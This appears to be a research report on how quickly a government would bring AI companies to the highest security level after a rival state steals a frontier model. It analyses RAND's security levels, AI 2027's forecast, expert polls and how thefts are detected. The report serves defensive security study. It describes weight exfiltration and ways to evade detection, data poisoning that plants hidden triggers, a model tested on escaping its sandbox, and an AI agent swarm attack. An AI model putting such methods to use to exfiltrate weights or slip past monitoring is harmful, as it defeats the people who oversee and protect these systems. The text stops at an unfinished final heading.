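# How fast a government would tighten AI security after a rival steals an advanced model

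## What could be stolen, and what the highest level of security means

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable AI models. A rival government that stole a copy of one would avoid the cost of building its own, and states have stolen much less valuable industrial secrets. The forecast in this report is conditional on a foreign state having stolen a highly capable model and the victim's government having found out. The questions are whether that government would intervene urgently to raise security at its AI companies to the highest level, and how many months this would take. An intervention is urgent if the government immediately issues orders or commits money, staff or facilities, rather than only giving advice. Most of the evidence concerns the United States as the victim and China as the thief.

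A "stolen model" can mean several quite different losses, and the technical definition of "the highest level" of security is weaker than the phrase suggests.

### What a rival can take

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, billions of which a program adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief would want the weights above all because they are the product of the computing power, data and know-how that went into training, and whoever has them doesn't have to repeat it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. To run a stolen model, the thief also needs computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words),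 and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. An expert may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods a company uses to train its models and make them run better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel to its study of weights, reports that the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Each year, better methods had the same effect as roughly tripling the hardware, which would make them useful to a country short of chips. Such a method may fit into a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at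 a party.

A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model at once. Stolen secrets are useful only to a thief who can train a model, but a state with chips, data and engineers can apply a stolen method to every model it trains from then on. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard certain secrets as more valuable, in some respects, than any single model, though a thief without the chips and engineers would struggle to use them. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

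Through distillation, a rival can copy some of a model's ability without breaking in or obtaining its weights. The rival sends the model a great many questions, often through the ordinary customer service, and trains its own model on the answers. RAND lists distillation among the routes of attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, counts a model's outputs among the assets that need guarding, because a rival could distil from them. But a company that sells access to its model is selling those outputs, so a government that wants to stop distillation has to think more about accounts and customer checks than about protecting the weights. The hard case for the forecast is the theft of weights, which is also the focus of most discussion of the highest security level.

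A developer can't undo a leak of its model's weights the way it can change leaked passwords or patch a faulty program. When people use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can close accounts, watch for abuse and refuse requests. It can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's machines, and neither a court order nor a cyberattack could confirm that every copy was gone. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

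Hardening means changing systems, buildings, staffing and procedures to make another theft more difficult. After the theft, it can protect only the next model, because the rival is already running the stolen one in its data centres. Speed therefore matters more the sooner the next model will be finished. Suppose the company finishes a much better model four months after the theft, and hardening takes twelve. The better model is then exposed for eight months to a rival that has just shown it can get in. If the next big improvement is two years away, taking twelve months to harden does far less damage.

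### Five grades of attacker, five of defence

After interviewing about thirty experts, RAND sorted attacks into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the defence that would stop an attack of the matching grade.

| Attack | People | Time | Budget | Who typically mounts it | Matching defence |
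|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; hackers who attack at random | SL1 can likely stop it |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opening | SL2 can likely stop most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely stop it |
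| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | SL4 can likely stop most |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | SL5 could plausibly stop most |

An insider is someone with authorised access who steals or leaks, by choice or under pressure. Insiders have little money and no team, but RAND put them in OC3 because defending robustly against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate.

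The grades describe operations, and one country can mount several kinds. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. A frontier model could plausibly be one of those targets, especially once a state has stolen one and seen what it can do. If a government pushed its companies only as far as SL4, they would be protected against routine espionage but still vulnerable to an OC5 operation, which the government would have most reason to fear.

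RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks in its grade, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most". The caution reflects a disagreement among the experts. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

It is also hard to say whether a company has "reached SL5". RAND's benchmark for each level lists the measures it estimates to be the minimum, and RAND warned readers against treating the list as a complete standard. An inspector can check whether a company has carried out everything on the list, but that doesn't prove the company could stop an OC5 operation. Nobody can observe that ability directly, because a successful theft that goes unnoticed looks the same as no theft.

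### What "WSL5" promises

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives numerical definitions for RAND's security levels. It is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over much of the research at the leading companies and China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027. Dean splits RAND's scale into weights security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and secrets security levels (SSL1 to SSL5). A company is at WSL5 if it has a 95 per cent chance of preventing an OC5 operation from stealing the weights of its frontier model in under two months.

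That is much narrower than "theft-proof", partly because one attempt in twenty still succeeds. A state that made six attempts in a year, each with a 5 per cent chance, would have about a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they would not be, because defenders and thieves both learn, but it shows roughly how quickly a small risk grows when an opponent keeps trying.

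OC5 operations take years, so the two-month time limit presumably covers only the removal of the file. Dean ties the limit to the rate at which data must leave the building and uses a figure of 2 terabytes a month, which is about six megabits a second, or roughly one high-definition video stream. A data centre that holds its outgoing traffic far below this rate could satisfy the definition even if a thief could extract the weights slowly over a year. In the world of AI 2027, where each model soon makes the last one obsolete, year-old weights are worth little and the limit is sensible. If progress is slower, a theft that takes a year may still be worthwhile, and meeting WSL5 would not rule it out.

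WSL5 covers only weights. For secrets, Dean imagines ranking the company's most useful information from the past month and taking the top 10 kilobytes of plain text. SSL5 means a 95 per cent chance of holding an OC5 attacker to no more than one kilobyte of it, about the length of a short paragraph. Dean says that stealing secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but this is an underestimate, since 2 terabytes is two billion times one kilobyte. No limit on outgoing traffic will stop a theft that small, and Dean reckons that around 1,000 employees of the leading American company had fairly broad access to such information and could probably reproduce it from memory.

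Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have their own scale for secrets, which they call "insight security levels". They accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and only level 2 on its secrets. A minister who announced that the country's AI companies had reached "level 5" would therefore have to say whether that applied to weights, secrets or both.

### The stages of delay

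Between the theft and the finished defences lie four stretches of time:

**total delay = time to discover + time to attribute and decide + time to issue a lawful order or agreement + time to build**

Discovery happens when the company or an intelligence agency notices the intrusion. Security specialists call the time between a thief's entry and its discovery the dwell time. Attribution is a judgement, with stated confidence, of who did it. Officials then have to agree on a response and make it binding through, for example, an order, a contract or a new law. Building covers everything after that, from new facilities to the vetting of staff. Two forecasts can seem to conflict merely because one counts from the theft and the other from its discovery, which leaves out the time before anyone noticed.

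In the United States, the AI companies and many parts of the government would share this work. The companies own the records that might reveal a break-in, and they would build much of the new security. The National Security Agency (NSA) might learn of the theft by intercepting the thief's communications. The FBI investigates espionage within the country, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian organisations defend their networks. The White House would have to decide how to respond. The Department of Commerce houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with the companies on testing their models. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, and the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, have long experience of guarding secrets. Congress supplies the money and any new powers. It is less clear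 who would lead. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has urged the White House to set clear roles and Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists has criticised an executive order under which the director of the NSA both sets the standard for "covered frontier models" and decides which models meet it.

The four stages add up to the total time only if each waits for the one before. A company can start hardening its security on the day it finds the intruder, while the FBI is still working out who sent him and lawyers are still drafting the order. As an invented example, discovery might take one month, the decision two and the order one. With the twelve months that Dean forecasts for building, the total is sixteen months if the stages run in sequence, or thirteen if building starts on the day of discovery. On these figures, even an instant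 political decision would save only three months, because building takes most of the time. Starting early could save even less, since some of the work may have to wait for government money or vetting.

Companies can even start building before the theft, which is the idea behind the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together AI companies, security engineers and government specialists. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group says it aims to enable American AI companies to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the group's draft standard, put the figure at six months, but they make clear that companies must plan facilities and special hardware years ahead and cannot add them at short notice. The target is therefore for companies that have prepared, and should not be applied to one that starts from nothing after a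 theft.

"The government acts within months" and "security reaches SL5 within months" are therefore different claims, and evidence for one may not support the other. An order signed three weeks after the theft is discovered would make the first claim true without settling the second. In Dean's scenario, the American government learns of the theft within a month and steps in to help, yet the leading company still needs most of the year to reach WSL5. But RAND thought that companies would probably need the national security community's help to put all the SL5 measures in place, and most of the security professionals Dean polled also expected them to need government assistance. If they are right, companies won't reach SL5 unless the government acts, and even immediate action would only start the longest stage.

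## What experts have estimated

Dean's *Security Forecast* reports a poll that appears to cover almost exactly how likely a fast response would be. Ten people answered it on 23 January 2025 in an online forecasting session on AI security at FAR.Labs, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, California. They gave a 32.8 per cent chance that, if the US government finds out China has stolen an AI that scores 100 per cent on a hacking test called Cybench, it will "intervene urgently to bolster security to SL5 within 6 months". SL5 is the highest security level.

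The other 67.2 per cent covers very different outcomes. The government might do nothing or only give advice, it might act within days but stop at SL4, or it might pay for everything the engineers ask for and see them finish in the eighth month. The 32.8 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that the government would act at all.

### Today's models already meet the condition

Cybench consists of 40 problems from four professional-level hacking competitions. In these "capture the flag" contests, teams break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. At least one human team solved each problem, and the fastest team took between 2 minutes and 25 hours, depending on the problem. Dean estimated that the best American model could solve 40 per cent of the problems in December 2024, and forecast 80 per cent for December 2025 and 100 per cent for December 2026.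 His version of the test gives the AI ten attempts at each problem and requires it to cost no more than human experts would.

A model effectively reached the full score eight months early. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic published the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench problem it faced, in all ten trials of each. For technical reasons, Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 problems, so the card doesn't establish a score of 100 per cent on the whole test. Chris Meserole, who heads an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, told a House subcommittee that June that Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench task. But his testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), cites the same system card, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

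Other companies are at a similar level. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, claims a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, another hacking test. A state that stole a leading American model today would almost certainly get one that meets the poll's condition.

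When the respondents answered, AI was still far from a perfect score, and they presumably pictured a system that would alarm officials. Dean took a perfect score to mean that an AI could complete half of the hacking tasks that occupy a team of five experts for about five hours. Mythos Preview seems roughly that capable. According to Anthropic, outside testers saw it complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed a simulation involving industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured test environment. The model in the question therefore exists, and several companies now have something like it, so its theft might startle officials less than the respondents assumed. But officials have also had longer to learn what such a model can do. It's hard to say which effect is larger, and nobody seems to have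 asked the respondents again.

### Starting or finishing within six months

The question is unclear about what has to happen within six months. A respondent could take it to mean that the government begins an urgent push for SL5 in that time, or that the companies reach SL5 by the end of it.

If the respondents were estimating the chance that an urgent push for SL5 would start within six months, they were pessimistic about politics. They thought there was about a two in three chance that six months would pass without one, with all the building still to be done. If they were estimating the chance that the work would be finished within six months, the 32.8 per cent depends on both political will and engineering. The chance of an urgent intervention starting in that time must then be higher, since some would start promptly but finish later.

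An earlier poll sheds some light on the engineering half. At a FAR.Labs workshop on 16 November 2024, 27 of 30 participants responded to three statements, which Dean also reports:

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier model weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 (15%) | 2 (7%) |
| No AI company will voluntarily achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and US government help | 17 (63%) | 5 (19%) | 5 (19%) |
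| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with a budget above $100 billion, SL5 for an entire frontier AI effort would take less than six months | 6 (22%) | 6 (22%) | 15 (56%) |

More than half of these people rejected the idea that a government could get a company to SL5 in under six months, even with more than $100 billion and priority over every other defence concern. Fewer than a quarter accepted it.

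This makes it harder to read the January answer as an estimate of finishing. To finish in six months, the government has to commit itself and the engineers have to succeed in time. If the January respondents gave a fully committed government a 50 per cent chance of finishing within six months, they must have been about 66 per cent sure that it would commit itself to arrive at 32.8 per cent overall. If they gave the engineers only a 40 per cent chance, they must have been 82 per cent sure that the government would commit itself. If they gave the engineers a 30 per cent chance, their overall estimate would have been below 32.8 per cent even if they were certain of the government's commitment.

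The ambiguity matters a great deal for the political half of the forecast. The respondents may have thought an urgent push for SL5 unlikely. Or, if they shared the November group's doubts, they may have thought urgent intervention quite likely but expected delays in building SL5.

The two polls needn't contradict each other. They may have had largely different respondents. Someone who gives an event a 35 per cent chance will tick "disagree" when asked whether it would happen, so the November majority may have thought finishing within six months was improbable, not impossible. The November statement also covered a company's entire AI effort, while the January question didn't specify how much had to be secure. Still, a respondent would need either great confidence in Washington or unusual optimism about engineering to put the chance of finishing at 32.8 per cent. Perhaps some respondents estimated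 the chance of starting and others the chance of finishing, in which case the average doesn't measure either.

### Turning the percentage into months

A probability for a single deadline doesn't fix an expected time. That takes a further assumption about how the chance is spread over the months. The simplest one is that SL5 is equally likely to arrive in any month, provided it hasn't arrived already. If the 32.8 per cent refers to finishing, there is a 67.2 per cent chance that the companies are still short of SL5 after six months, so the monthly chance *p* has to satisfy

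**(1 − p)⁶ = 0.672**

which makes *p* about 6.4 per cent. The chance of having reached SL5 then passes one half after about 10.5 months, which is the median time. By month 12 it stands at 1 − 0.672², or about 55 per cent.

Nobody can rebuild a company's security in the first week, though, so a constant chance from day one is unrealistic. If the work takes at least four months, which falls within the SL5 Task Force's target for prepared companies, all of the 32.8 per cent chance must fall in months five and six. That requires a much higher monthly chance, about 18 per cent, and if that rate continues, the median falls to about 7.5 months.

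A longer minimum produces an earlier median because the calculation holds the 32.8 per cent fixed. The more of the first six months a minimum rules out, the faster the work must go in the remaining time. Someone who believes in a long minimum ought to doubt the 32.8 per cent. Halving it to 16.4 per cent while keeping the four-month minimum moves the median from 7.5 months to 11.7.

The government might also never reach SL5, because it loses interest, decides that SL4 is good enough, or meets successful resistance from the companies. A 20 per cent chance of never reaching SL5 raises the median time to about 11 months, and a 40 per cent chance raises it to nearly 14. If the chance is half or more, there is no median, because the probability of reaching SL5 never exceeds one half.

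Disagreement among the respondents has a similar effect. If half of them said 60 per cent and the other half said 5.6 per cent, the average would also be 32.8 per cent, but the first half would expect SL5 fairly soon and the second half would expect to wait for years. Weighting the two halves' forecasts equally again gives a median of nearly 14 months.

| Assumption added to the 32.8 per cent | Median time to SL5 | Chance of SL5 by month 12 |
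|---|---|---|
| Same chance every month | 10.5 months | 55% |
| No finish possible in the first four months, same monthly chance afterwards | 7.5 months | 80% |
| Same monthly chance, but 20% chance of "never" | 11.2 months | 52% |
| Same monthly chance, but 40% chance of "never" | 13.6 months | 48% |
| Half the respondents said 60%, half said 5.6% | 13.7 months | 47% |

Each of these assumptions fits the poll equally well. Under all of them, the 32.8 per cent is the chance of finishing. If it is the chance of starting, the median must also include the building time. With a constant monthly chance, the median rises to 16.5 months if building takes six months, and to 22.5 months if it takes twelve.

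### How AI 2027 arrived at twelve months

Dean quotes the 32.8 per cent and concludes that a top-priority government effort would "therefore" take about 12 months to get from WSL3 to WSL5, his versions of the security levels for weights. He doesn't show a calculation. Twelve months is slightly longer than the median for a constant monthly chance, so it is a reasonable reading of the poll, though hardly the only one. In his forecast the security of the two leading companies develops as follows:

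| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US company, weights (WSL) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Leading Chinese company, weights (WSL) | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Leading US company, algorithmic secrets (SSL) | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5 |

The decimals stand for partial progress. In whole levels, the American company is still at WSL3 in April 2027 and reaches WSL4 by August.

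These twelve months begin in December 2026, before the theft, which Dean places in early 2027. If China stole the model in February and the US government found out in March, only nine months would be left until December. Measured from discovery, the scenario is therefore a little faster than the 12-month figure suggests. At the constant monthly rate worked out above, the poll the scenario uses gives about a 45 per cent chance of finishing within nine months.

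Dean expects the growing value of the models, as well as the theft, to draw the government in, and he forecasts that the company will start improving its security before anything is stolen. In his forecast, the Chinese company goes from WSL1.2 at the end of 2025 to WSL5 two years later without an American theft to prompt it. Beijing has already brought its AI companies together in one national effort, and it fears American sabotage. We therefore can't tell from his forecast how much the theft speeds up American security improvements.

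He also assumes a lot of help from AI. The American company's AIs double the pace of its research in December 2026 and multiply it a thousandfold a year later. They become better at hacking than any human, so they can find and repair flaws in the company's defences. Once they do most of the research, the company can cut the number of employees with access to its most valuable secrets from 2,000 in December 2026 to 100 at the end of 2027. A government couldn't restrict access so easily at a company that still relied on human researchers. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, was ahead of Dean's schedule in hacking, but Anthropic judged at the time that it wasn't close to replacing research scientists. If AIs take over research later than Dean assumes, 12 months looks too short.

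His forecast for secrets is less settled than his forecast for weights. In his figures, the American company reaches SSL5 in December 2027, but in the accompanying text it gets there in 2028, after another three to six months of work. The obstacle is spies, and respondents to the January poll saw a 51 per cent chance that an American government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if it had chosen its staff to avoid this. For a Chinese project, they put the chance at 31.7 per cent.

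### Two answers that the scenario moved upwards

The January respondents also gave a 46.9 per cent chance that, if a state stole frontier weights from the United States in 2027, the US government would find out in under a month. Dean puts the chance higher because he expects closer government scrutiny by 2027, and in his scenario the government finds out within four weeks.

The respondents also put the chance that Stargate, OpenAI's very large data-centre project, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028 at 41.5 per cent. This estimate was not conditional on a theft. It is fairly hopeful compared with the November poll, in which most participants thought no company would reach SL5 without legal pressure and government help, but securing one cluster is less work than securing everything a company does. Dean adjusts this figure upwards too, and predicts that the leading American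 effort will reach WSL5 around the end of 2027.

Both changes make the response faster, though he explains them openly and a scenario has to choose one course of events. The people he polled thought it more likely than not that the discovery would take longer than a month or never happen, and that no such cluster would meet SL5 before 2028. The timetable in AI 2027 is therefore his own judgement, informed by the polls, and shouldn't count as a second expert estimate alongside them.

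The probabilities for discovery and response can be combined. If the speed of discovery had no bearing on the speed of response, the chance of discovery within a month followed by SL5 within another six would be

**0.469 × 0.328 ≈ 0.15**

or about 15 per cent. That is the chance of the whole sequence taking no more than about seven months from the theft, provided the discovery comes in the first.

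Fast discovery and a fast response probably go together, because an intelligence service that watches the AI companies closely enough to notice a theft within weeks is more likely to know whom to call and what needs fixing. In that case 15 per cent is too low. The most these answers allow is 32.8 per cent, which assumes that every fast response follows a fast discovery and that the government always finds out eventually. The questions also differ in scope, since the one about discovery covers thefts by any state, but only in 2027, while the one about the response names China and gives no year.

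### How much ten answers can tell us

The January figures may come from only nine people. Dean lists the January poll as ten people with a 90 per cent response rate, which would give nine respondents, although he refers to ten participants in his notes. He lists the November poll as 30 people with the same response rate, which gives 27 respondents.

With so few respondents, a single answer can noticeably change the average. If one of ten people had said 90 per cent rather than 10, the average would have been eight points higher. Dean doesn't say whether his figures are means or medians, though their decimals suggest means. He also doesn't publish the individual answers, so it's unclear whether most respondents were close to one third or a couple of optimists pulled up the average of a sceptical group.

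The average answer of 32.8 per cent is less precise than its decimal place implies. As a rough illustration, if the ten answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average opinion of all such experts would run from about 15 to 51 per cent, even if the ten were a random sample. Assuming a constant monthly chance, a 51 per cent chance within six months means a median time of just under six months, and a 15 per cent chance means a median of more than two years.

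The ten respondents were people who came to a session on AI security, not a random sample, and Dean describes the participants in his polls as security professionals. They are well placed to judge how difficult the work is, but have less of an advantage in predicting what a president, a few agencies and Congress will do about it. They probably also take the theft of AI models more seriously than the average official does, and may therefore overestimate how alarmed officials would be. If so, the true chance of a fast response is lower than they said.

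The November poll has more answers but the same selection problem. Even in a random sample, 15 "disagree" answers out of 27 would be consistent with anywhere from about 37 to 72 per cent of all experts disagreeing. The most reliable result is that 78 per cent expected a state to steal weights before 2030, since only two people disagreed.

Both polls are also old by the standards of the field. The January session took place three days after a change of president, before it was clear how the new administration would treat AI companies. The SL5 Task Force had not yet published its draft standard, which gives a government specific requirements to impose. The poll would be easy to repeat with a few hundred respondents, including former White House and intelligence officials. The new poll should ask separately when the government would intervene and when the companies would reach SL5.

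### Estimates that answer neighbouring questions

Several other forecasts and surveys cover parts of the problem, but none of those below estimates how quickly a government would bring its companies to SL5 after a theft.

Some experts have estimated how long stronger security would take to build. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, said the group aimed to give American companies the option of SL5 within three years, though she thought the work needed to take one or two years. She also estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few beginning on SL4, which makes Dean's starting point of WSL3 at the end of 2026 plausible. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the highest level could take five years of research and development.

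The estimates of three or five years assume a different effort from Dean's estimate of twelve months. Thiergart was describing preparation by a group of about forty people from across the industry, without the urgency a theft would create. Dean assumes that the government makes the work a top priority and that highly capable AIs do much of it. The longer estimates still matter if a theft happens before May 2028, three years after Thiergart's talk. The government may then have to pay for unfinished research and development, which money speeds up less reliably than it speeds up installation.

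*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, on the government's ability to respond. It covered 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87 per cent of whom were serving or had served in the US government. Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 per cent chose speed of response, the most common answer. Legal and regulatory frameworks came next with 48 per cent, followed by coordination between government and companies with 38 per cent. One respondent wrote of the national security community: "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." Others complained that there is no process for turning a warning into a decision.

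These people know the government from the inside, and their answers suggest it would respond slowly. But the question was about AI-driven threats in general. A government that is too slow against an automated cyberattack, where minutes may count, may still be fast enough to secure a company over several months. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also recruited through professional networks, so their sample, like Dean's, probably leans towards people who already worry about AI.

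War games would be another source of evidence, because players have to decide under pressure instead of naming a probability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew on tabletop exercises and crisis simulations to write their questions, but their survey reports opinions, not how long players took to act. The November poll also came from a scenario-planning session, but Dean gives only the participants' answers. Even a well-documented game would mainly help estimate how long a government takes to decide, because players can declare a data centre secure without doing the work of securing it.

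FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked with the AI 2027 team's models, reports that three of the scenario's authors have revised their forecasts since publication. All three moved towards later dates during 2025, and two moved back towards earlier ones in early 2026. These forecasts concern how soon AI will be able to do the work of programmers and researchers. The revisions matter here only indirectly, because if automation comes later, so does the AI help on which Dean's twelve months depend.

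The relevant questions on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, are about thefts and leaks. One is whether anybody will steal or leak a frontier company's model weights before 2030. Only six people had answered it by December 2024, and a leak by an employee would count even if no foreign state was involved. A newer question concerns an incident in July 2026, when a "swarm" of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, 14 Metaculus forecasters gave a 7 per cent chance that somebody would confirm before 2027 that the swarm had taken any OpenAI weights. That figure reflects both the chance of a theft and the chance that anyone could establish it within a few months.

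## How a government would learn of the theft

Respondents to Dean's January 2025 poll gave a 46.9 per cent chance that Washington would learn of a theft of frontier weights in under a month. Records of real break-ins suggest that it would usually take longer. In the espionage cases that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated during 2025, attackers went undetected for a median of 122 days (*M-Trends 2026 Report*). If the chance of discovery is the same every day, that median implies about a 16 per cent chance of discovery within 30 days.

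Dwell time starts when the intruder enters, but he may not copy the weights until weeks or months later. If the daily chance of detection is constant, this delay doesn't affect the expected time from theft to detection, because an intruder who has gone unnoticed for three months is as likely to be found in the next 30 days as he was in his first 30. But a thief who copies the file and leaves gives the defenders less to find, so the daily chance probably falls after the theft.

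The 122-day median also excludes undiscovered intrusions. If, for illustration, one espionage intrusion in three were never discovered, the median for all espionage intrusions would be about 244 days, twice the published figure.

However, AI companies probably watch their weights more closely than Mandiant's typical client watches its files. Mahmood's (2026) testimony to a House committee, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, quotes Anthropic's head of security as saying in 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the file that contains the weights. No dwell times for AI companies alone seem to have been published, so the poll's answer may still be right, but these companies or the government would have to detect an intrusion much faster than past victims have.

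### Why nothing goes missing

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and does not interrupt the service to customers. In 14 per cent of Mandiant's cases, the attackers told the victim about the break-in, mostly to extort money, but a spy would want to keep the theft secret.

The company can notice the theft only from traces of the copying, such as an odd login, a record that a program read the file containing the model's weights, or an unusual flow of data out of the building. Reading the file isn't suspicious in itself, since the company's own servers load the weights whenever they start another copy of the model.

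A skilled intruder can avoid leaving some of these traces and delete others. Mandiant describes attackers who copy a whole virtual disk from the storage system underneath a machine, so security software running inside the machine records nothing. Others hide in routers and similar devices that can't run such software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that these devices have little storage and the malware may exist only in their memory, which leaves investigators little to examine. Intrusions that used one such program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average.

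Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. Intruders in espionage cases go undetected for a median of 122 days, so at these companies the record of how the intruder got in will be gone in more than half of such cases before anyone looks for it. Mandiant warns that victims without good records may have to assume the worst about what the intruder took. Washington might therefore first hear that somebody could have copied the weights at any time in the past five months, and that the company can't tell whether anyone did. Officials would then have to decide whether to treat this as a theft.

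### The company and the firms around it

Victims discover intrusions sooner on their own than through outsiders. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives a median time to discovery of about nine days for intrusions that companies detected themselves and 25 days for those they heard about from outsiders. These figures cover every kind of attack, including easily noticed ones by criminals, so they understate how long a careful state would go undetected.

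A company's own monitoring provides the most detailed evidence of what happened. Good logs can show which account opened the model file, when, and how much data left. They are much less useful for identifying who was behind the theft, because state hackers commonly work through rented or hijacked computers in other countries.

Monitoring works less well against an insider, who has a legitimate reason to open the files. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took more than two thousand pages of the company's AI secrets in 2022 and 2023. Prosecutors charged him in 2024.

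Outsiders gave the first warning in 34 per cent of Mandiant's cases, and victims did in 52 per cent. A cloud provider runs the systems beneath its customers' machines and may see copying there that the customer can't. A security firm investigating a different victim may find a server where the same hackers have stored files from several companies. Finding the weights there would be strong evidence that they had left the developer's systems, and would link the theft to a known group, but this depends on the hackers being careless.

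Companies catch distillation much sooner than the theft of weights, because a rival distilling a model has to query it through the company's own service, while a state that has the weights doesn't need an account. According to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic said it often banned accounts used for distillation within two hours of a campaign's start.

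### Spies, defectors and informants

American intelligence agencies might learn of the theft by spying on the rival state, for example by intercepting messages between the hackers and the laboratory that receives the stolen model. This could reveal a theft that left no trace at the company, and it would provide the most direct evidence of who was responsible. How quickly the agencies found out would depend on whether they already had access to the people involved, and there are no public figures for how long this takes.

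An intercept can still mislead, because a hacking unit may exaggerate its success to its superiors, or may have taken an old model or only part of the file. The analyst also has to recognise what the hackers are talking about. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, warns that Chinese hackers could know more about the companies' unreleased models than American leaders do. In that case, an analyst might not recognise a model's internal code name in an intercepted message. An agency that wants to detect such thefts therefore has to learn about the models beforehand.

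A defector could reveal the theft, but one might arrive at any time or never. If he brought even a small piece of the stolen file, the company could compare it with its own weights, and a match of a few thousand numbers would leave almost no doubt that they came from the same model. Without such proof, officials would have only the defector's word, which they would have to check against other sources because people who want asylum or money have reasons to embellish.

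Informants can also come from the victim company. If executives keep a break-in quiet, an employee may tell an official or a journalist. That employee can confirm that the company believes it has lost something, but may know little about who took it.

### A rival model that looks familiar

The rival might reveal the theft by releasing a model that behaves like the stolen one. American companies would test it for the stolen model's turns of phrase and unusual mistakes. A sudden jump in ability would also raise suspicion, since Mahmood estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones.

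None of this would prove a theft of weights, because distillation also produces such resemblances. DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT, which Mahmood takes as a sign that the company had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in September 2026. Even distillation is hard to establish from the outside. After reports that DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, had trained models on the answers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, International Business Times UK pointed out that similar outputs alone couldn't prove it.

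Comparing the models' weights would be far more conclusive. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and a lightly altered copy of an American model would match the original too closely for coincidence. But a state that stole a model would be very unlikely to publish it.

A developer could prepare for this by training its model to give a peculiar answer to one secret question. Mahmood describes research in which as few as 250 documents planted a hidden trigger in a model. He discusses this as a method of sabotage, but a developer could use it to mark its own model. A stolen copy would probably still give the peculiar answer, whereas a distilled model probably wouldn't, because the rival wouldn't have known to ask the question. The developer would still need to question the rival's model, so this method might never reveal the theft if an intelligence service used the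 stolen model only for its own hacking.

### Who has to report a theft

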